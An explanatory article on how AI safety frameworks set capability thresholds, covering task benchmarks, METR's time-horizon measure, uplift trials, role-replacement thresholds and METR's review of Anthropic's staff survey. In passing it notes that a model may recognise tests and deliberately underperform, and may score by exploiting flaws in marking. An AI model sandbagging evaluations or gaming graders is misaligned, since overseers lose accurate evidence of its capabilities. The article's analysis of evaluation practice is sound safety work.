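# How AI safety policies define capability thresholds: by tasks, professional roles or economic impact

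## What a capability threshold does in a safety policy

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company's or government's written policy requires stronger safeguards, set in advance. The safeguards may be security against theft, limits on who can use the model and for what, monitoring, or reports to an authority. AI developers began publishing these thresholds in late 2023, in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Two years later, they appeared in nine of the twelve company policies covered by *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By then, California and the EU had also begun to ask developers for thresholds.

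A capability threshold makes a developer's obligations conditional on what its model can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the approach, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must hold the model back until they are. People can agree to this without agreeing on when X will arrive, or whether it will. Those who expect X next year can expect the protections soon, while those who find X far-fetched can expect to do little beyond testing. Security teams can also plan and hire for the protections in advance. Anthropic (2026) described its original policy in much the same terms, as a response to risks that did not exist when the company wrote it but could emerge quickly.

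### From threat to safeguard

A safety policy turns a concern about AI into a working protection in five steps: a threat scenario, a threshold statement, an indicator, a determination and the safeguards. An error in any step can undermine the others. For example, an invented developer called Wexcombe might be concerned about water supplies.

The threat scenario is a story about how harm could happen. In Wexcombe's, a person with no security training uses the model to break into the control computers of a town's water plant and cut off the supply. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes two ways to build such stories. Analysts start from a catastrophe and ask what AI could contribute, or they start from what the model can do and ask where that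 could lead. Either way, they may pick the wrong story. Perhaps the real danger is an experienced gang that uses the model to attack two hundred plants in one night, which Wexcombe will miss because all its later work concerns amateurs. Or perhaps the plants all have hand valves and the staff can restore the supply within an hour, in which case Wexcombe is about to spend a lot of money to prevent a minor harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that thresholds may be too strict because companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was.

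Wexcombe then writes its threshold statement: the model can "significantly help" an untrained person take control of a water plant. Whether a model meets this threshold depends on what its help is compared with. If the baseline is a search engine, a fairly ordinary chatbot may already qualify. If the baseline is last year's model, each new release can add too little to count, even though after five releases the amateur can do the job. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Real policies use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices with biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether a model makes possible something that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, do not. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that company thresholds also often fail to specify whether a novice or an expert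 is using the model, so testers who consider only novices can underestimate the danger.

Loosely worded thresholds have caused trouble at Anthropic. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026), the company wrote in April 2026 that "many models already" gave the "significant help" described in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, if the threshold was read literally, but that this reading missed the risk it had in mind. That same month, Anthropic (2026) reworded the definition of its AI research threshold after readers noted that the language could be clearer.

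The indicator is the measurement that serves as evidence. Wexcombe wants to know the uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. The most direct test would be to have fifty amateurs attack a working water plant with the model's help and compare them with fifty who had only a search engine. Because Wexcombe can't do that, it builds a replica of a plant's network, lets the model attack it twenty times, and treats five successes as a warning. This measures what the model does alone, which differs from what an amateur does with its help. The warning level is deliberately low so that safeguards begin when the model is near the ability, before it clearly has it. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes this kind of buffer.

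The score can mislead in both directions. Testers who give the model a poor prompt and no tools may see it fail where a patient attacker would succeed, so a low score means little without elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A high score may show only that the model had memorised the solution to the replica from the internet. Tests can also become saturated, which means that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. Anthropic ran into a related problem with biology. Its models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time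 they finish.

A company or an authority then makes a determination, which is the formal decision that a model has or has not met the threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. Wexcombe's model breaks in four times out of twenty, and six times when the testers run it again. Its chief executive knows that deciding the model has met the threshold will delay the launch by three months. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company a similar reason not to declare that it had reached the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. Companies sometimes decide more cautiously. In 2025, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that its GPT-5 model met the company's High threshold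 for biology, but treated it as High anyway. Outsiders have trouble checking either kind of decision because companies often rely on private tests, as Anterola and colleagues complain.

Suppose Wexcombe says yes. It adds filters that refuse questions about plant controls, and it moves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to a more secure server. Users may still find a jailbreak, a pattern of dialogue that gets a model to break its rules, and anyone who steals the weights can strip out the protections. So many companies then check whether the safeguards make the model acceptable to deploy or train further. The Frontier Model Forum describes this check as a threshold of its own. Sometimes the right safeguard isn't available. The research institute RAND has defined a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and considers it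 "currently not possible" to meet. Anthropic cited that judgement in February 2026, when it restructured its policy and dropped its earlier commitment to pause.

### What a threshold can count

Wexcombe stated its threshold as something the model can help a person do. Policymakers have a choice of quantities:

- Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, and the EU's AI Act uses it as a first filter.
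- A model meets a task threshold by succeeding at specified tasks or reaching a test score, for instance a given time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time.
- AI meets a role threshold when it can do the job of a specified kind of professional or team, such as all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.
- AI meets an acceleration threshold when it makes AI progress faster by a stated factor, which in Anthropic's policy is two.
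- An economic threshold is a trigger set on measured productivity, output, revenue, employment or monetary damage.
- A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself.

The standard classification is coarser. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sorts thresholds into compute, capability, risk and outcome-based. Compute is easy to measure but a weak guide to danger, since better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, and a very large model may be harmless. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Risk is the most directly linked to what society cares about, but it is also the hardest to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum regards capability as an effective compromise between compute and risk, though a capability threshold alone doesn't always account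 for how people will use a system.

Meta uses outcome-based thresholds, the newest of the four types. The developer lists outcomes that it will not tolerate, writes scenarios that would lead to them, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This testing takes place before any such outcome occurs. An economic threshold is met only after the economic effect has occurred, and the classification has no category for it. Task and role thresholds both count as capability thresholds. Thresholds based on research acceleration fit that category less well, because the speed of a company's research depends on its staff and chips as well as its models.

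### Capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a set of abilities at which a developer must add safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, defined by likelihood and severity. In their example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to do X dollars' worth of damage may rise by no more than Y percentage points. Other industries have set specific numbers. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and in the British nuclear industry a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

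A risk threshold concerns forecast damage, while an economic threshold concerns damage or output that has already been measured. The dollar figure in the example can make the two easy to confuse.

A little arithmetic shows what a capability test leaves out. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Say that forty people a year try to break into water plants, one in a hundred succeeds, and a success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $4 million a year. Wexcombe's model raises the success rate to five in a hundred, which makes it $20 million, so the model has added $16 million. If news of the model also brings in another forty people, the total is $40 million and the addition is $36 million. The replica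 test bears on P and on nothing else. N depends on how many people want to attack and can get hold of the model, and h depends on things like hand valves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes this criticism of company frameworks in general: their thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the circumstances that decide how much of it there will be.

Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds "more principled" because these thresholds refer directly to harm. A regulator could set one limit, in lives or dollars, for both hacking and biological weapons. If companies instead write a separate capability threshold for each, they may allow far more danger in one than in the other. A limit set beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

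Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and how vulnerable the targets are. A company that faces a risk limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes this easy to do. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting risk thresholds first, tracing how a model could lead to harm to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed those thresholds, and then relying mainly on the resulting capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

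Two years later the estimates were still poor. Anterola and colleagues estimated the expected harm from cyberattacks in dollars, but only as an illustration, and they chose many of the inputs themselves. They declined to give a number for biological weapons because nobody can observe any of the three terms. Company documents tend to include at most one of the two parts of a risk threshold, severity and likelihood. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but sets no likelihood for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds even to that definition.

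### Judging the alternatives

Policies use proxies for risk, and the choice between them depends on how easily each can be measured, how easily it can be gamed and how early it gives a warning. Compute is fairly simple to count, whereas two careful people may look at the same evidence and disagree about whether AI could replace a research team. A company that writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the threshold has been met can game the process by wording the threshold loosely, putting too little effort into elicitation or rerunning the test until it gets the result it wants. The model may also distort the result, since one that recognises a test may underperform on it, as Anterola and colleagues warn. Leading indicators change before the effect of concern occurs, and lagging indicators change only afterwards. Wexcombe's replica can give a warning before anyone outside the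 company has used the model. Insurance claims from towns without water would be much stronger evidence, but they would arrive only after the harm had occurred.

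## Thresholds set by tasks and test scores

Task thresholds are comparatively easy to check because a computer can often grade the results. Choosing tasks that represent the danger is hard, and as models have improved, it has also become hard to find tasks that the best ones still fail.

### From a threat to a pass mark

Wexcombe can't test its whole water plant scenario, so its security experts look for the step at which amateurs now get stuck. That step might be getting from a plant's office network, which amateurs can usually break into, to the pumps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls such a step a bottleneck and gives laboratory skill as its biological example. Wexcombe writes thirty tasks around its bottleneck, from reading a network diagram to taking over a simulated pump controller. If the experts have picked the wrong step, all the later measurements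 may be accurate but irrelevant to water plants.

Wexcombe then pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take, which gives it a scale of difficulty. METR did this for software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, for the first version of METR's task suite. The professionals worked in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had about five years' experience on average. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, with the goal of making it thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

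Each task needs a pass mark. Kwa and colleagues mostly used the score that the humans had been aiming for, but for seven research-engineering tasks they used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Wexcombe also needs a pass mark for the whole set, and decides that safeguards will begin when the model completes half of the tasks that take a professional about four hours. Both figures rest on Wexcombe's guess about how good a model must be before an amateur could rely on it, since the tasks themselves don't determine either one.

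Elicitation comes next. METR's staff try a new model on a small practice set, choose its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in repeated steps) and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run a larger, separate set, with six attempts at each task, and check whether the model had enough room to work and whether it got any scores by exploiting flaws in the marking. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

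Even careful testers get different results from different set-ups. When METR (2026) moved the same tasks to new testing software, two of the five models it compared scored significantly lower, apparently because those two were sensitive to the prompts and tools. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though it thought the tests were unlikely to have greatly underestimated the model's capabilities.

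Finally, Wexcombe adds a safety margin. Anthropic's original policy had a "6x scaling buffer", meant to leave room for models to grow between a warning and the threshold. The company later conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

### How the time horizon works

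A pass mark for one set of tasks is hard to compare with a pass mark for another. METR's time horizon puts them on a common scale, the time that a skilled human needs. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that the fit produces for each model. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms the formula is the same as

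p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When a task's length t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter, since 1 / (1 + 0.25) is 0.8.

Take a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and β equal to 1. The curve predicts the following:

| Time a skilled human needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
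| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

These numbers are realistic for early 2025. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's results. These horizons imply a β of almost exactly 1. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

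A policy that mentions "one-hour tasks" therefore has to give a success rate as well. The model in the table has a time horizon of one hour at a 50% success rate, but only 15 minutes at 80%. Which rate matters depends on the threat. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can try again after a failure, while 80% may be too low for a model running unsupervised inside a company to achieve much. Nobody has good figures for much higher rates. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be 36 seconds, but METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it accurately.

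A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works. On tasks that they complete, models are typically several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore always succeed or always fail at the particular two-hour task that a policy covers, and the developer can't tell which from the horizon alone.

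Equal steps in the time horizon also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and thirty. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to thirty has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from thirty minutes to five hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold. A company that set its warning level at a tenth of its threshold could have a comfortable margin or almost none, depending on where the threshold was.

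### METR's results in November 2026

The best models' horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

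METR needed new tasks to get those readings because models had become too capable for the old ones. Locating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that it fails. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but a month later the suite was nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

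Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Timing just two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would mean paying for 3,200 hours of specialist work. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that were supposed to take eight hours or more. The upper end of the scale, where the thresholds now matter, therefore depends partly on METR's estimates for the other 26.

The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation, but did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring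 philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found improvement on the tasks that are hard to score. Measurement is getting harder, roughly because testers can automatically mark the work that models are already very good at, while much of what remains needs an expert to read and judge it.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time of METR's horizons was more reliable than the horizons themselves. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

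This helps forecasters, who mostly care about the trend, but a threshold depends on the level. The choice of tasks can also alter the trend. When METR switched to the larger suite, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were largely the same.

A developer also needs a larger margin under the faster trend. Suppose Wexcombe tests twice a year and wants a warning before any model reaches an eight-hour horizon. If horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of 1.8 between tests, and a warning level of about four and a half hours is low enough. If they double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 3.2, and the warning level has to be about two and a half hours. Neither level leaves time to build the safeguards, and both are low enough only if the trend holds and the measured horizon is accurate.

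### Anthropic's 2-to-8-hour checkpoint

Anthropic's policy once had a checkpoint much like Wexcombe's benchmark, based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Meeting it would be an early sign that a model might be on the way to automating research. The original policy named placeholder tasks for testing this kind of autonomy. Anthropic later replaced them with others it considered a stronger test of the two-to-eight-hour standard, and acknowledged in October 2024 that one could read its policy as requiring a formal amendment for the change. The episode was minor, but it shows that a company can keep a threshold's wording and still change what a model has to do to meet it.

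In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into one for full automation of entry-level research work and another for a dramatic acceleration of progress. The company still used task-based tests as indicators, although neither threshold is a list of tasks.

By METR's measure, the best models passed through the whole 2-to-8-hour range in less than a year. In 2025, o3 reached tasks of about two hours and Claude Opus 4.5 tasks of a little over five, and in February 2026 Opus 4.6 reached about twelve. These figures are for a 50% success rate, and models would have taken longer to meet a stricter standard. Still, a checkpoint at that level is now little help in telling which of the leading models is closest to automating research.

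When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it decided that the model had not met the threshold for entry-level research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this was because most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

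In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though saturated tests can't support that rating.

A developer in this position can write harder tasks, as METR did, or change what the threshold measures. Anthropic has partly done the second for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it replaced the loose "significantly help" wording with a threshold for AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to threat actors without meeting the new threshold.

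### Uplift trials

A model that fails a test on its own might still give an amateur the one piece of advice they lack. A novice can also fail with help from a model that knows the answer, if they don't know what to ask or can't carry out the instructions.

Uplift trials test the person and the model together. The organisers recruit novices and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Both groups attempt the same proxy task, a harmless sequence of steps that requires the same skills as the dangerous one. The difference between the groups' success rates is the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum treats these trials as a form of threat simulation, best suited to models that have already passed the bottleneck tests. The trials are slower and more expensive than automated tests, but they rely less on experts having identified the right bottleneck.

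Small trials are often inconclusive. Suppose Wexcombe recruits a hundred amateurs and gives half of them the model. Five of the fifty without the model take over the simulated plant, and ten of the fifty with it do. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the model may be no help, or it may be far more dangerous than the result suggests. Wexcombe would need about four hundred people to halve the width of the interval. A policy that requires safeguards only after "significant" uplift should therefore specify what happens when a trial is too small to detect it.

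Another way to measure uplift is by how long people take to reach a given result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach on AI research. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

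Unlike a novice trial, this pilot had no group working without a model. It measured how much more the newer model helps than the older one, but not how much either helps compared with no model. Policies that compare each model with its predecessor also miss this total effect, which is how risk creep happens. Three successive speed-ups of 1.8 times, for example, would make people almost six times as fast as they were at the start. However, comparing models with each other may soon be the only practical option for research work, if researchers are no longer willing to work without AI.

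### What a pass implies, and what a failure implies

A model that passes METR's tasks can do self-contained work with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, but most jobs aren't like that. The people METR timed also started each task with no prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. On a few issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make fixes as the code's maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. At those ratios, an "eight-hour" task might take an insider about half an hour to an hour and a half.

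Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks for messiness, using 16 factors such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. In later work, METR found that scores dropped substantially when its researchers judged a model's whole output and not only whether it passed automatic tests, since code can pass these tests and still be unacceptable to colleagues.

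The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. He found that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios call for some caution, because Naam inferred the models' horizons from a general index of many benchmarks instead of using METR's measurements directly, and because the tasks that staff give a model are not a standard sample of work. Some of those tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But even if the true gap were several times smaller, a developer could not assume that a model's benchmark horizon matches the length of job it can do at work.

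Testing models on real work is a more direct check, and it supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Other testers have built benchmarks from paid freelance projects for similar reasons.

How much the gap between clean test tasks and real work matters for safety depends on the threat. Research relies heavily on judgement and context, so a pass on clean tasks overstates the danger that AI will replace researchers. An attack on a water plant is messy in some ways, because networks are badly documented and the staff may respond. But it resembles a benchmark in that the attacker knows at once whether the pumps have stopped and can often try again.

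The main argument for keeping task thresholds is that failing a test is better evidence than passing it, because real attacks are messier and require more than the test task. If a model can't take over a simulated controller with full instructions, good tools and twenty attempts, it is unlikely to manage in a real plant where nobody has written the instructions. A developer that fears it has overlooked some ability can give the model extra help, and if the model still fails, the evidence that it lacks the ability is stronger. The Frontier Model Forum expects that bottleneck tests can establish that risk is low in this way, by showing that an essential step remains out of reach.

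This argument holds only if the experts picked a step that attackers need and the testers got the model's best performance, which is harder if the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. A model that fails the task on its own could still help an attacker.

When those conditions hold, a model's failures on tests can be strong evidence that it lacks a capability. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and thought the evidence, chiefly the staff survey, was inadequate. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own evaluations had since indicated that Opus 4.6 was incapable of research in key domains.

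Developers can't make this argument about a model that passes every test, but they can still make it about smaller and older models, which in practice are most of the models they release. For these, the Frontier Model Forum suggests a test that takes even less work, checking that the model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks than one already judged safe.

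## Thresholds set by replacing a professional role

Some companies define a threshold as the ability to do a whole job, because a model can pass every test of self-contained tasks and still be unable to do one. Such a threshold can't saturate as a benchmark does, because a model that can do the whole job has met it. But it is hard to tell whether a model can do the whole job. No company has a test for that, and the evidence so far consists mostly of partial tests and staff opinions.

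### Four wordings

The best-known role thresholds are about AI research. If a company's models could do its researchers' work, the company could run many copies and might then improve its models faster than anyone could study the risks.

From March 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic defined its AI R&D-4 threshold as full automation of the job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic now considers its research threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A large enough acceleration of AI progress would also meet it.

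OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One way to reach the Critical level is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. In the newest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, the automation level covers AI that can do the work of a research team at comparable cost.

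| Threshold | Worker | What AI has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI R&D-4 | One entry-level researcher, working remotely | The whole job | Not stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and engineers | All of their jobs | Within a factor of five |
| OpenAI's High level | A mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Have the impact of an assistant | Not stated |
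| Google DeepMind's automation level | A research team | The team's work | Comparable |

Replacing an entry-level, remote-only researcher requires much less ability than replacing Anthropic's entire research staff. An entry-level researcher gets projects from someone else and can consult a manager when they go wrong. "Remote-only" also excludes work that has to be done on site. To replace the entire staff, models would also have to do the work of its most senior scientists, including deciding what everyone else should work on. Models that could replace all but a dozen of the staff would still not meet this threshold.

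Anthropic therefore replaced an early threshold with a much later one, but kept part of the early one's purpose. AI R&D-4 called for security against thieves who don't work for a state, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for a similar case once staff rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets. This condition depends on how people use a model, which can meet it without replacing anyone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concluded that some of its models already met the condition. The policy no longer has an intermediate threshold for the risk that research itself speeds up, though Anthropic acknowledges in it that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

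OpenAI has an intermediate step, its High level, which calls for stronger security. At the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### Cost, supervision and the year

Suppose Anthropic's research staff cost $1 billion a year, and a set of AI agents could do all their work for $6 billion. On the natural reading of "within a factor of five", these agents don't meet the threshold. If the price of computing then fell by a third, they would cost $4 billion and meet it without having become more capable. A cost limit makes sense for predicting what a company will do, since few companies would pay fifty times as much for the same research. It is less reassuring as a guard against theft, because a government that stole the model might be willing to pay that much.

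None of these wordings specifies how much supervision a model can need and still count as doing the job. Entry-level researchers normally need some, such as a weekly meeting, but a model that someone has to correct every hour is a tool. A company has to decide where between these a model starts to count as a replacement. OpenAI avoids the problem at its High level by describing an assistant, which leaves the researcher in charge.

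OpenAI defines its threshold by the model's impact, so the model needn't resemble a research engineer. It could be useless at planning and make up for that by writing code very quickly. But applying the definition requires knowing how much a good mid-career assistant would have added to each researcher's work in 2024. Nobody has measured this, because OpenAI did not give every researcher such an assistant that year.

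The date in OpenAI's wording is still an advantage, because research jobs are changing quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A researcher who joins today may spend much of the week instructing AI agents and checking their work. If "the job" means whatever staff currently do, it will keep shifting towards what AI can't do yet, and models could improve for years without getting much closer to replacing anyone. Specifying a year prevents this shift, but Anthropic's threshold for its research staff doesn't include one.

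### The February 2026 survey

Tests are less likely to underestimate a model's ability to do AI research than its ability to help make weapons. An attacker may try harder than the testers did to get dangerous biological help from a model, but for AI research, the developer tries hardest. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may use evidence of its own progress in speeding up that research alongside its tests. A company that uses a model every day has probably seen close to the model's best performance.

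In its February report, Anthropic used both tests and experience to assess whether Claude Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, even though the company was replacing the AI R&D-4 threshold that same month. It reasoned that a model that can't replace an entry-level researcher certainly can't replace the whole staff.

The tests gave little support for ruling out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6. The model was at or near saturation on most tasks in one internal suite of research problems. On another suite, built from scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own projects, it scored 0.613. The suite's designer had set 0.6 as the score below which the company could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so the test could not rule out that equivalence for Opus 4.6. These results help explain why Anthropic admitted, when it released the model, that ruling out AI R&D-4 had come to depend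 on subjective judgement.

The remaining evidence was a staff survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding. It reported that none of them thought so. They said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous task on its own for a week and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Some said it had "raw power" but lacked taste and didn't revise its plans when it learned something new.

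The same people estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Doubling a researcher's output adds roughly as much as one equally productive colleague would. The comparison is rough, because self-reported figures are unreliable and OpenAI's baseline is 2024. Still, a company using OpenAI's definition could have taken this survey as a sign that the model was at or near the High level, while Anthropic used it to show that the model could not replace a beginner. Both could be right, since a model that greatly helps a researcher may still be unable to work alone.

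### METR's criticisms of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, examines the survey in detail. METR was most concerned about the answer options. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen employees had put the chance at 40%, they would have chosen the same answer as people who thought it impossible, and Anthropic would have reported the same result.

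This is a serious weakness in a survey meant to rule something out. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model hadn't, and a 40% chance would hardly have been enough to show that. OpenAI made a similarly cautious decision in another area in 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model. METR suggested that Anthropic add an option for less than 1%, or let people enter any percentage.

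The survey's framing may also have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed Anthropic's next level of protection. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue, along with the small sample. It doubted more seriously whether staff could judge such things at all, because its earlier trial had found that developers were poor judges of AI's effect on their own work.

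The reported count was also wrong. Five of the sixteen people had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, but one of them never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that fifteen people considered replacement unlikely, some only after a follow-up conversation, and one gave no answer. In its original review, METR rated the miscounted answer a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of those conversations.

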